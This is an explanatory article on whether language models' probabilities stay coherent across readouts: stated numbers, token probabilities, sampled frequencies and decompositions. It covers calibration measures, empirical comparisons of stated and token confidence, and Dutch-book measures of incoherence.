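# Coherence of language model probabilities across different ways of asking

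## Ways to get a probability from a model, and what coherence requires

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, including by answering questions. People use these models as advisers and forecasters, and many of their questions call for a probability, such as the chance of a flood, a recession or a particular diagnosis. A user can ask the model for the number directly. A researcher can also read the probabilities that the model computes for the words "Yes" and "No", ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask about parts of the question and calculate the probability from the answers.

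A set of probabilities is *coherent* if they could all come from one probability distribution. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and, on the same evidence, gives a dry day a 45% chance is incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) suggest in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that users may implicitly trust a model's forecasts to reflect one coherent picture of the world. They found that incoherence was common and often sizable across the fifteen models they tested.

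### A distribution over words

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

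A language model gives a probability distribution over strings, so the probability that "Yes" follows a question about tomorrow's ferry is not itself the probability that the ferry will run. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has learned to imitate text will write "heads" about as often as people write it in that context. This depends on their habits as well as on the coin, so the model's probability for "heads" need not be 0.6. Writers tend to mention a banana's colour when it is green, for example, so a model that imitates text gives green bananas too high a probability. A model that has learned to give correct answers should write "heads" every time, because always naming the likelier side gets the most tosses right, so its probability for "heads" is close to 1 instead of 0.6.

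A model also splits a claim's probability among different wordings of it, such as "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even if the claim itself is very likely to be true.

Wagner and Abend conclude that, short of training a separate estimator, the theoretically sound method is to have the model write the probability down. Their argument is about what each number ought to measure and doesn't establish how well current models do at either task. They acknowledge that the probabilities models write down are often poorly calibrated.

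### Four readouts

A *readout* is a procedure that turns a model's output into a probability for a claim. In the example used here, the claim is that a certain ferry will run tomorrow, and every prompt begins with the same timetable and weather report.

A *stated probability* is a number the model writes when someone asks how likely something is, with a prompt such as "What is the probability that the ferry runs tomorrow? Reply with a number between 0 and 1." Lin and colleagues named this "verbalized probability", and much of the literature still uses their term. This method works with any model that produces text, but the numbers tend to be coarse. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) noticed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that models seem to favour multiples of five per cent.

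A *token probability* comes from the logits. For example, a researcher gives the model the prompt "Will the ferry run tomorrow? Answer Yes or No" and reads the distribution over the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Some probability always goes to tokens that are neither answer, so the usual formula is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, first add up the variants of each answer that differ only in capitals or spacing. They also record the answers' total probability before dividing, because when that total is small, the result depends on only a small part of the distribution. A common variant, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer and uses the probability of "True" as the model's probability that the answer is correct. For answers longer than one token there are several conventions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026)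 lists the likelihood of the whole sequence and versions that correct for its length.

Chain-of-thought reasoning and restricted access to logits both limit this readout in current practice. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) shows that the answer's token probability is then conditional on that reasoning. After a page of argument for "Yes", a high probability for "Yes" may reveal little about how uncertain the answer seemed at the start. Terranova and colleagues also note that the companies behind frontier models often withhold logits. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the GPT-5 series error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

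A *sampled frequency* needs no such access. The researcher sends "Will the ferry run tomorrow? Answer Yes or No" twenty times, in separate sessions, and takes the share of replies that say "Yes". Free-text replies must first be grouped by meaning. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) drew sixteen replies per question and had a language model group them. In their main experiments, this was the same model that had written the replies. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token distribution before each draw. Reading the frequency as a degree of belief requires assuming that the model's answers vary exactly as much as it is uncertain. Matta and colleagues call this assumption "sampling faithfulness" and remark that studies usually leave it unstated.

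A *decomposition* is a probability for a question that the researcher computes from the model's answers to the question's parts. To find the probability that a ferry runs tomorrow, for example, the researcher can ask "What is the probability of a storm tomorrow?", then "Suppose there is a storm tomorrow. What is the probability that the ferry runs?", and then the same question supposing there is no storm. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) puts each part in a separate call so that no answer can influence another.

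### The rules

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states them as three rules. No probability is negative. Something certain has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The rest follows quickly. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so

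P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

*Complementarity* requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to 1. The same rule applies to the probabilities in any *partition*, a list of claims of which exactly one is true. If a ferry must leave on time, leave late or not leave at all, probabilities for those three outcomes that sum to 1.2 are incoherent.

The *conjunction rule* is that P(A and B) can never exceed P(A) or P(B). A can be true with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The last term is at least zero, so P(A) is at least P(A and B). The same argument applies to P(B). More generally, if one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as probable.

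The *product rule* brings in conditional probability. P(B given A) is, by definition, the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is true as well, or P(A and B) / P(A), provided that A has some probability to begin with. Multiplying out,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Finally, let A₁, A₂ and so on form a partition. B must come true together with exactly one of them, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of "B and A₁", "B and A₂" and the rest. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes this step as a kind of forgetting: we add up the detailed cases and stop caring which of them holds. Applying the product rule to each term gives the *law of total probability*:

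P(B) = P(A₁) × P(B given A₁) + P(A₂) × P(B given A₂) + …

A claim's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Decomposition uses this formula.

Matta and colleagues argue that a model's answers should be coherent even across separate sessions, because separate prompts still ask for estimates of quantities in one probability space. A person who gives odds on Monday for rain, and on Tuesday for rain with cold, must still follow the conjunction rule if the evidence has not changed. What coherence requires also depends on which outcomes are possible. If "runs" and "is cancelled" leave room for a third possibility, the two probabilities need not sum to 1. Li and colleagues guard against this by repeating in every question that exactly one of the listed labels applies.

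### What coherence leaves out

None of these rules depends on what actually happens, so a researcher can check them before anyone knows what happens with the ferry. It also means that a model's probabilities can be coherent and still be wrong.

*Calibration* means that probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Lin and colleagues note that even perfect calibration does not bring the score to zero, because the score also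 depends on how close the forecasts are to 0 and 1.

Suppose a football forecaster gives a probability of 1/3 each to a home win, a draw and an away win before every match. Her forecasts are coherent. They are even calibrated when pooled, since exactly one in three of the outcomes comes true. But they give no information about any particular match, and her Brier score stays at about 0.22 however much she could have learned about the teams. Coherent forecasts can be even worse than this. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by precisely 150%, which violates no rule of probability.

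A model can also easily be calibrated without being coherent. Matta and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it attaches its own average accuracy to every answer. For example, a model that gets 60% of quiz questions right could always report 0.6. Asked three times for the birthplace of a minor poet, it may answer Lima, Quito and Bogotá, with 0.6 each time. At most one of these is correct, so their probabilities should sum to no more than 1, but they sum to 1.8. The calibration is also fragile because it depends on the set of questions as well as the model. On the questions that the model gets wrong, 0.6 is far too high.

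A model can be repeatable without being coherent. For example, it could give a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6 every time. In practice, answers vary. *Repeat noise* is variation between answers to an identical request, and *rewording noise* is variation between answers to differently worded requests with the same meaning. Either can by chance keep two probabilities from adding up to the correct total. *Persistent incoherence* is what remains after a researcher averages out the noise. Potash regards it as the more serious failure because asking again does not remove it.

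### One question, four answers

In a hypothetical example, a haulier wants to know whether the ferry will run tomorrow and tries all four readouts on the same model.

| Readout | What the model returns | Probability that the ferry runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "0.70" | 0.70 |
| Token probability | Yes 0.72, No 0.18, other tokens 0.10 | 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 |
| Sampled frequency | "Yes" in 19 of 20 replies, at temperature 0.5 | 0.95 |
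| Decomposition | storm 0.40; runs if storm 0.20; runs if no storm 0.90 | 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.62 |

A probability distribution gives each claim only one probability, so the four numbers cannot all be the probability of the same thing. Sampling temperature explains some of the disagreement. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens, which turns four to one into sixteen to one, or a probability of 0.94, and 19 replies out of 20 is close to that. The sampled frequency and the token probability therefore come from the same logits, and the difference between them is due more to the temperature setting than to anything about the ferry.

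The inconsistency between 0.70 and 0.62 is harder to excuse, because every number behind it is a stated probability. The law of total probability requires the direct answer to be an average of 0.20 and 0.90, weighted by the probabilities of a storm and of no storm. A direct answer of 0.70 would require a storm probability of about 0.29, but the model said 0.40. The sampled frequency of 0.95 is higher than both conditional answers, so no storm probability could reconcile it with them.

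Further questions reveal more violations. Suppose the model assigns 0.40 to "the ferry does not run tomorrow". Together with the 0.70 for "runs", the total is 1.10, but complementarity requires 1. Suppose it also assigns 0.15 to "there is a storm and the ferry runs". This satisfies the conjunction rule, since 0.15 is below both the 0.40 for a storm and the 0.70 for the ferry running. But it violates the stricter product rule, which multiplies the 0.40 for a storm by the 0.20 for the ferry running given a storm and so requires 0.08.

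Many studies measure gaps between probabilities in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a given change in probability counts for more near 0 and 1. Potash notes that a move from 1% to 2% is about as large on this scale as one from 33% to 50%. Near the middle, 0.1 log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. The log-odds of 0.70 are 0.85 and those of 0.62 are 0.49, so the haulier's gap of 0.08 in probability is 0.36 in log-odds. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash first moves any answer more extreme than 0.01 or 0.99 to the nearer of those values.

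Suppose the haulier sends a lorry to the quay whenever the probability that the ferry runs is above 0.65. The haulier would send it on the stated 0.70, but not on the probability from the decomposition or on the 0.60 implied by the answer of 0.40 for the ferry not running, even though the sea and the ship are the same in each case. Li and colleagues see the same danger in automated systems that flag a claim or call in a human once a probability crosses a threshold, because what the system does can depend on whether somebody phrased the question positively or negatively. A bettor who could trade at such inconsistent odds could guarantee a profit.

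The numbers 0.70, 0.62 and 0.60 are equally good candidates for the model's *credence*, its degree of belief in the claim from 0 to 1, and the rules give no way to choose among them. The model may have no settled credence about the ferry, or it may have one that the readouts distort. Matta and colleagues observe that a broken rule shows only that the beliefs are incoherent, the readout misreports them, or both.

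## Stated probabilities compared with token probabilities

In the ferry example, the stated probability was 0.70 and the token probability was 0.80. Several research groups have measured this kind of gap in real models. They mostly use quiz questions and look at the model's probability that an answer is correct, usually an answer it has just given. Researchers call this probability the model's *confidence*.

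Agreement between two readouts is separate from how well either one predicts correctness. Two doctors who see the same patients can each diagnose 80% of them correctly and still disagree about 40% of them, if they misdiagnose different patients.

Researchers mostly use two measures of how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. To compute *expected calibration error* (ECE), they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A lower ECE is better. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy has an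 ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

### Reading confidence from the tokens

The simplest recipe looks only at the first token of the reply. For multiple-choice questions, it extends the ferry example's Yes/No formula to the option letters:

confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)).

Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.30 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.01 for D, which leaves 0.60 for all other tokens. Renormalizing over the four options raises A's probability to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that their choice of normalization changed expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. Models can also favour an option because of its position in the list. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, therefore asked each question several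 times, rotating the options so that each one appeared in every position.

A researcher should worry about the 0.60 outside the four letters. If most of it belongs to "The", the model is probably about to write a sentence such as "The answer is B", and the recipe has assigned 0.75 to an answer the model was not going to give. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a related fault in their own grading program, which looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. When they asked models to reason before answering, measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Changing only the grading rule recovered most of the loss.

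Open questions have no list of options, so the researcher has to score the whole answer. The product of the token probabilities tends to be small for long answers just because they are long. A common correction is the *length-normalized* probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In a made-up example, a researcher asks a model who was president of the United States in 1962. The model's three most likely replies are:

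| Reply | Token probabilities | Product | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kennedy" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "John F. Kennedy" | 0.30, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| "JFK" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three replies name the same man, and their probabilities sum to 0.88, but no single reply scores close to that. With length normalization, "John F. Kennedy" scores almost twice as high as "Kennedy", even though it is a less likely reply, because "F." and "Kennedy" are nearly certain once the reply has begun with "John". The three length-normalized scores sum to 1.26. Since a reply can be only one of these strings, the scores cannot be probabilities from a single distribution, even though the token probabilities behind them are coherent.

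This splitting of probability is especially severe in translation, because most sentences have many good translations. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) point out that a low token probability may mean only that several valid words could fill the same position.

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing, which recovers the 0.88 in the Kennedy example. For open questions, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, sampled five replies, had a second model group them by meaning, and summed the probabilities in each group. They then computed the *semantic entropy*, which rises as the probability spreads over more meanings.

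P(True), which has the model judge a proposed answer, gets around the problem differently. Kadavath and colleagues used it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). With the same renormalization as before, the confidence is

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.08 when shown the answer "John F. Kennedy", its confidence in that answer is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Other names for Kennedy no longer take probability away from the answer, because the model is choosing between "True" and "False" rather than between names. However, the model is now judging an answer it was given instead of producing one, and its confidence may differ between these two tasks.

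### Asking for a number

Many studies of stated probabilities use a prompt from Tian and colleagues' *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and nothing else. Others use a different scale. Zhang and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and divided the rating by ten. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had the model choose from ten named classes, from "No chance" for 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1, and used the midpoint of the chosen class.

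Researchers can ask the model for an answer and a stated probability in one reply, or they can show the model its own answer later and ask for the probability then. A third design uses one prompt to get the token probability and another to ask for both an answer and a stated probability. Grimbly used this design and notes that the two prompts can produce different answers. When they do, the two probabilities are about different claims, so a gap between them is not evidence about coherence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* requires the stated probability, the token probability and the judgment of correctness to all concern the same answer.

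Models use only a few of the available numbers when they state a probability. Marashian and colleagues asked Aya23 and Llama3-70B for a confidence between 0 and 1 in each word of a translation, and every response was a multiple of 0.1. For Aya23, 97% were multiples of 0.2. Magistral Small, a reasoning model that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested, put about 92% of its answers in the top confidence class. When most answers have the same stated confidence, it can hardly distinguish doubtful answers from safe ones. Scores packed near 1 can also hide violations of the conjunction rule.

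The prompt strongly affects the number a model states, and sometimes whether it states one. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks before the question, which could raise the stated confidence but did not bring it closer to the token probabilities. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of film-review sentences and 0.6% of news items under one paraphrase of the task, but mostly gave usable numbers with the other prompts. Averaging over the prompts would have hidden this near-total failure and made the model look moderately good at following the format.

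Stated probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* gave models prewritten answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the dataset's standard form a probability 0.114 higher than another listed form of the same answer. They gave a correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning therefore shifted the stated probability about twice as much as replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The models did give low probabilities to gross errors, averaging 0.183 for answers that belonged to a different question.

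### Which readout predicts correctness better

Early results encouraged people to ask models for a number. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could learn to state calibrated probabilities in words. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues obtained well-calibrated token probabilities for multiple-choice and true/false questions. Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that in chat models, which developers train further on human ratings of their replies, stated probabilities were often better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities. A possible reason is that this training worsens the calibration of token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions often had token probabilities bunched close to 1.

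*Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities in their baseline by sampling. Their comparison is therefore closer to one between stated probabilities and sampled frequencies, and their baseline differs somewhat from the one used in later studies. In contrast to their results, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better than stated ones for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence.

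*Same Answer, Different Confidence* offers a partial explanation for this disagreement. The study tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for twenty combinations. It used Tian and colleagues' prompt to obtain each answer and its stated probability. It then measured the answer's token probability while changing only the text before the answer, so the answer, its stated probability and the verdict on its correctness stayed fixed. In one condition the answer followed a bare question, and in another it followed the full prompt that had produced it.

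| Readout | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated probability | the same in both comparisons | 0.702 |

A researcher comparing stated and token probabilities on the same answers would conclude that stated probabilities rank them better if token probabilities are measured after the bare question, but worse if they are measured after the original prompt. Token probabilities ranked answers better after the original prompt than after the bare question in all twenty combinations, and larger models with up to 72 billion parameters showed the same shift.

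Most of the change came from the instruction to answer briefly. With the bare question, the stated probability's AUROC was on average 0.153 higher than the token probability's. When the study instead asked for only a short guess, not a sentence, its AUROC was 0.019 lower on average. Adding the request for a probability made little further difference to the ranking. The Kennedy problem probably explains much of this. After a bare question, a model may be likely to start a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability however confident the model is in the fact. An instruction to be brief removes most of those competing full-sentence replies.

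The token probabilities were better calibrated on average, with an ECE of about 0.31 in both conditions, against 0.43 for the stated probabilities. But their errors went in opposite directions in the two conditions. They were usually too low after the bare question, whereas after the original prompt they were too high in all twenty combinations. Which condition looked better calibrated therefore depended on how many questions the model got right. In eight of the twenty combinations, switching conditions changed whether the stated or token probabilities had the lower ECE, by a margin too large to put down to chance.

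Other studies from 2026 mostly found that token probabilities predict correctness better than stated probabilities do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B on four-option factual questions, and token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated probabilities did. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found a smaller difference on open trivia questions, where Gemma's average answer log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75 and its stated confidence had one of 0.71. In translation, Marashian and colleagues found that both kinds of measure were weak at detecting mistranslated words, and that the better one depended on the model and the language.

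Stated probabilities are worst calibrated on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the five main models in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit answered between 16% and 29% of questions correctly, but their average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Every model had a higher ECE for stated probabilities (0.61 to 0.78) than for token probabilities (0.09 to 0.50). The problem remained when the models gave percentages instead of decimals. On four easier tests, stated probabilities usually had a similar or lower ECE, though the difference varied considerably. Grimbly found a similar pattern across languages. On school and university questions, stated probabilities were worse calibrated than token probabilities in African languages, where the models had less knowledge, but not in English.

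Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix if the researcher has some questions with known answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues divided GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 before applying softmax, which gave an ECE of 0.046. With only two options, this division would turn a probability of 0.99 into about 0.75. A poor ranking of answers by confidence is harder to fix. Grimbly measured the share of questions in African languages that a model could answer without exceeding its English error rate, starting with the answers it was most confident in. The share was 7.6%, and recalibration that kept the answers in the same order could not raise it.

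"Just ask" the model for its confidence is therefore no longer good general advice for someone who can read the logits. They should use the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer, and check its calibration separately. But most of these experiments used open models much less capable than the best available, and outside researchers can't run the comparison when a company withholds the logits.

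### How far the two agree

Stated and token probabilities agree only weakly in most of the direct tests. Zhang and colleagues compared the two probabilities for the option the model chose, using thirty models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and eight tasks that included grammar, paraphrase, causal reasoning and general knowledge. The correlation across questions, calculated separately for each combination of model, task and prompt, averaged 0.135. At that correlation, either probability accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other.

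Zhang and colleagues also averaged the confidence scores for each model, task and prompt, and the correlation between these averages was much higher, at 0.48. Some of this correlation came from combining models trained to follow instructions with base models, which have had no such training. The instruction-trained models scored higher on both measures, and among them alone the correlation between averages was about zero. A correlation between averages does little to help a user decide which particular answers to distrust.

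The correlation is weak partly because both probabilities often fall in a narrow range. If nearly every token probability is above 0.95 and nearly every stated one is 0.9, there is hardly any variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models, whose stated probabilities varied more, also had higher correlations. In the instruction-trained models, the correlation did not improve with size, and the larger ones often had token probabilities close to 1. With so little variation, the correlation can be low even if the two probabilities seldom differ by much.

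Stated and token probabilities differ widely on hard questions. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's MMLU-Pro results, stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence for the same questions. Rounding to the nearest tenth can't explain a gap that large. Two readouts can also fall on opposite sides of the correct value, as they do for Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their negations.

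Marashian and colleagues tried five ways of asking for confidence in the words or tokens of a translation, for five target languages. The rank correlation between stated confidence and token probability ranged from −0.14 to 0.18. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks, because a token's probability is low whenever there are good synonyms, whereas the stated confidence is about whether the chosen word is right. Both measures could therefore be sensible and still be nearly unrelated.

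Synonyms can't explain a low correlation on multiple-choice questions, because each answer is a single letter. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found higher correlations on these questions, of about 0.3 to 0.4, in the four models they tested. They had rescaled the token probabilities for calibration, and the stated probabilities were ratings that each model gave after seeing its own answer. The two measures are related, but more than four fifths of the variance remains unexplained.

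The most favourable result concerns how the two readouts respond to evidence. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models for probabilities over candidate answers, showed them evidence that favoured some candidates, and asked again. They fitted the equation

log q₁ = α × (log q₀ + log b) + c,

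where q₀ is a candidate's probability before the evidence, q₁ its probability afterwards, b the weight that the evidence gives it, and c a constant that absorbs the rescaling needed to make the probabilities sum to 1. If α is 1, the model multiplies its old probability by the weight of the evidence, which is the form of Bayes' rule. A larger α means that it exaggerates the combination and a smaller one that it damps it.

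For Llama-3.3-70B, on 191 graduate-level science questions, stated and token probabilities followed similar trends, although the token probabilities were noisier. For GPT-5.2, the median α was 1.06 with stated probabilities and 0.80 with token probabilities. If two candidates start out equally likely and the evidence favours one by four to one, these values give the favoured candidate a probability of about 0.81 and 0.75 respectively. These results are reasonably close, but the GPT-5.2 comparison rests on only thirty questions. It also covers only the size of the revision, so stated and token probabilities could respond to evidence in the same way and still start from very different values.

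### Where the stated number comes from

A stated probability might be the model's report of its token probabilities, distorted by rounding and by the prompt. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar view and call stated confidence a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text. Alternatively, the model might assess its answer in some other way, so that the stated probability contains information that the token probabilities don't.

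Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked for one of the ten confidence classes. They wanted to know whether the model forms a rating as it reads the answer and stores it, or works one out only when it reaches the request. To test this, they intervened on the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes at each token.

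The rating depended on the activations at the line break just after the answer. The model processes that token before it reads the request for a rating, so the activations there can't depend on the request. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between high-rated and low-rated answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. When they replaced the line-break activations for a high-rated answer with those for a low-rated answer to another question, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The same operations one token later did not change the rating.

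They also stopped the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking that token's direct access to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. The model had therefore largely formed its assessment before the request for a rating and retrieved it afterwards. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and much of it in Magistral Small.

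To see what the assessment contained, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from the answer's average token log-probability. It explained 4.9% of the variance in the ratings when the answer and the rating came from the same run, and 8.4% when the model rated the answer in a second run. The ratings from the two runs correlated at 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variance, so instability in the ratings cannot be the main reason the token probabilities predicted them so badly. Six summaries of the token log-probabilities, including the lowest, the highest and the first token's, together explained 10%. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

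The researchers conclude that the stated rating reflects how well the model judges the answer to fit the question, not just how readily it produced the answer. Changing activations just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for its first token, had no effect on the later rating, which supports this conclusion.

The 4.9% is weaker evidence by itself. Trivia answers are free text, and an average log-probability drops when an answer has several good wordings. A model that reported its total probability for "Kennedy" under all his names would also seem to be reporting something other than the token probability of one name. The six summaries do not account for this, because each describes only the string the model wrote.

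In a multiple-choice experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used Gemma's activations, taken after all four options and just before its answer, to predict its stated ratings and its token probabilities. The activations explained 39% of the variance in the ratings and 58% of the variance in the token probabilities. Most of this explained variance was not shared by the two measures. The activations explained 27 percentage points of the variance in the ratings that the token probabilities did not, and 45 points of the variance in the token probabilities that the ratings did not. Once the activations were in the regression, neither measure helped to predict the other.

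This evidence suggests that stated and token probabilities each reflect part of a richer internal state, and that the stated probability contains information the token probability does not. Despite this extra information, the stated ratings in the same experiment were worse than token probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

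## How a guaranteed betting loss measures incoherence

We can measure the disagreement between two readouts of one claim by subtracting one probability from the other. A whole set of probabilities is harder to score, because several rules may connect them and it is unclear how to compare violations of different rules. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that an earlier set of tests used a separate scale for each rule, which left no clear way to combine the scores. Money can provide a common unit. If we treat a model's probabilities as prices for bets, any incoherence lets a bettor guarantee a profit, and the size of that profit can serve as the score.

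In the ferry example, the model gave 0.70 to "runs" and 0.40 to "does not run". Suppose a bettor sells one bet on each claim at those prices, promising to pay 1 if the claim is true. The bettor collects 1.10 and, because exactly one claim will come true, pays out 1 and keeps 0.10 whether or not the ferry runs. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this one, which guarantees a loss for someone betting at their own stated odds.

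### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that Dutch books and incoherence always go together. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem for a finite list of events. The following two conditions are equivalent:

1. There is no Dutch book against the stated probabilities.
2. Some probability distribution gives every event on the list its stated probability.

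A bet with stake *b* on an event with stated probability *p* costs *bp* and pays *b* if the event happens. The bettor therefore gains *b*(1 − *p*) if it happens and loses *bp* if it doesn't. If the stake is negative, the bettor sells the bet instead of buying it.

No combination of bets can guarantee a profit against coherent probabilities. If a distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities, each bet's average gain under it is *p* × *b*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × *bp* = 0. Any combination of the bets also has an average gain of zero, so its gain cannot be positive in every outcome.

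The converse, that every incoherent set of probabilities allows a Dutch book, can be shown with geometry. Each possible outcome can be written as a list of ones and zeros that shows which events happen. For "runs" and "does not run", the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A coherent forecast is a weighted average of these outcomes, so it lies on the line segment between them. The forecast (0.70, 0.40) lies off that segment. With more events, the coherent forecasts form a solid shape with flat sides, and a flat surface can always be placed between this shape and a point outside it. The direction at right angles to the surface, pointing toward the shape, gives the bettor's stakes. Every outcome lies further in that direction than the forecast does, so the bets make a profit in every outcome. For the ferry, the direction is (−1, −1), which means selling equal amounts of both bets.

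Andrews stresses the value of having both directions. If no Dutch book exists against a model's answers, those answers will pass any other test of coherence. Satisfying a few chosen rules, such as complementarity and the conjunction rule, does not guarantee this.

### The largest guaranteed profit

The theorem only distinguishes coherent sets of probabilities from incoherent ones. To measure the degree of incoherence, we have to limit the stakes, because a bettor who doubles every stake also doubles the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no limit and therefore uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar require the absolute values of the stakes to sum to at most 1. Their measure of incoherence is the *arbitrage profit*, the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee under this limit.

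They first group the possible outcomes into *atoms*, where two outcomes share an atom if they belong to exactly the same events. Their events concern *z*, a stock's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. The events depend only on whether *z* is below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1, so there are four atoms. They then build an *incidence matrix* M with a row for each event and a column for each atom, where Mᵢⱼ = 1 if atom *j* belongs to event *i* and 0 otherwise.

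If *pᵢ* is the stated probability of event *i* and *bᵢ* the stake on it, the bettor's profit when atom *j* occurs is the sum of *bᵢ*(Mᵢⱼ − *pᵢ*) over all the events. The bettor looks for the stakes that make the worst of these profits as large as possible:

arbitrage profit = max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(Mᵢⱼ − *pᵢ*), where Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and all the limits are linear. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The result is never negative, because the bettor can always stake nothing.

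In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that do not overlap, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor does best by buying a third of a unit of the bet on each range and selling a third of a unit of the bet on the combined range.

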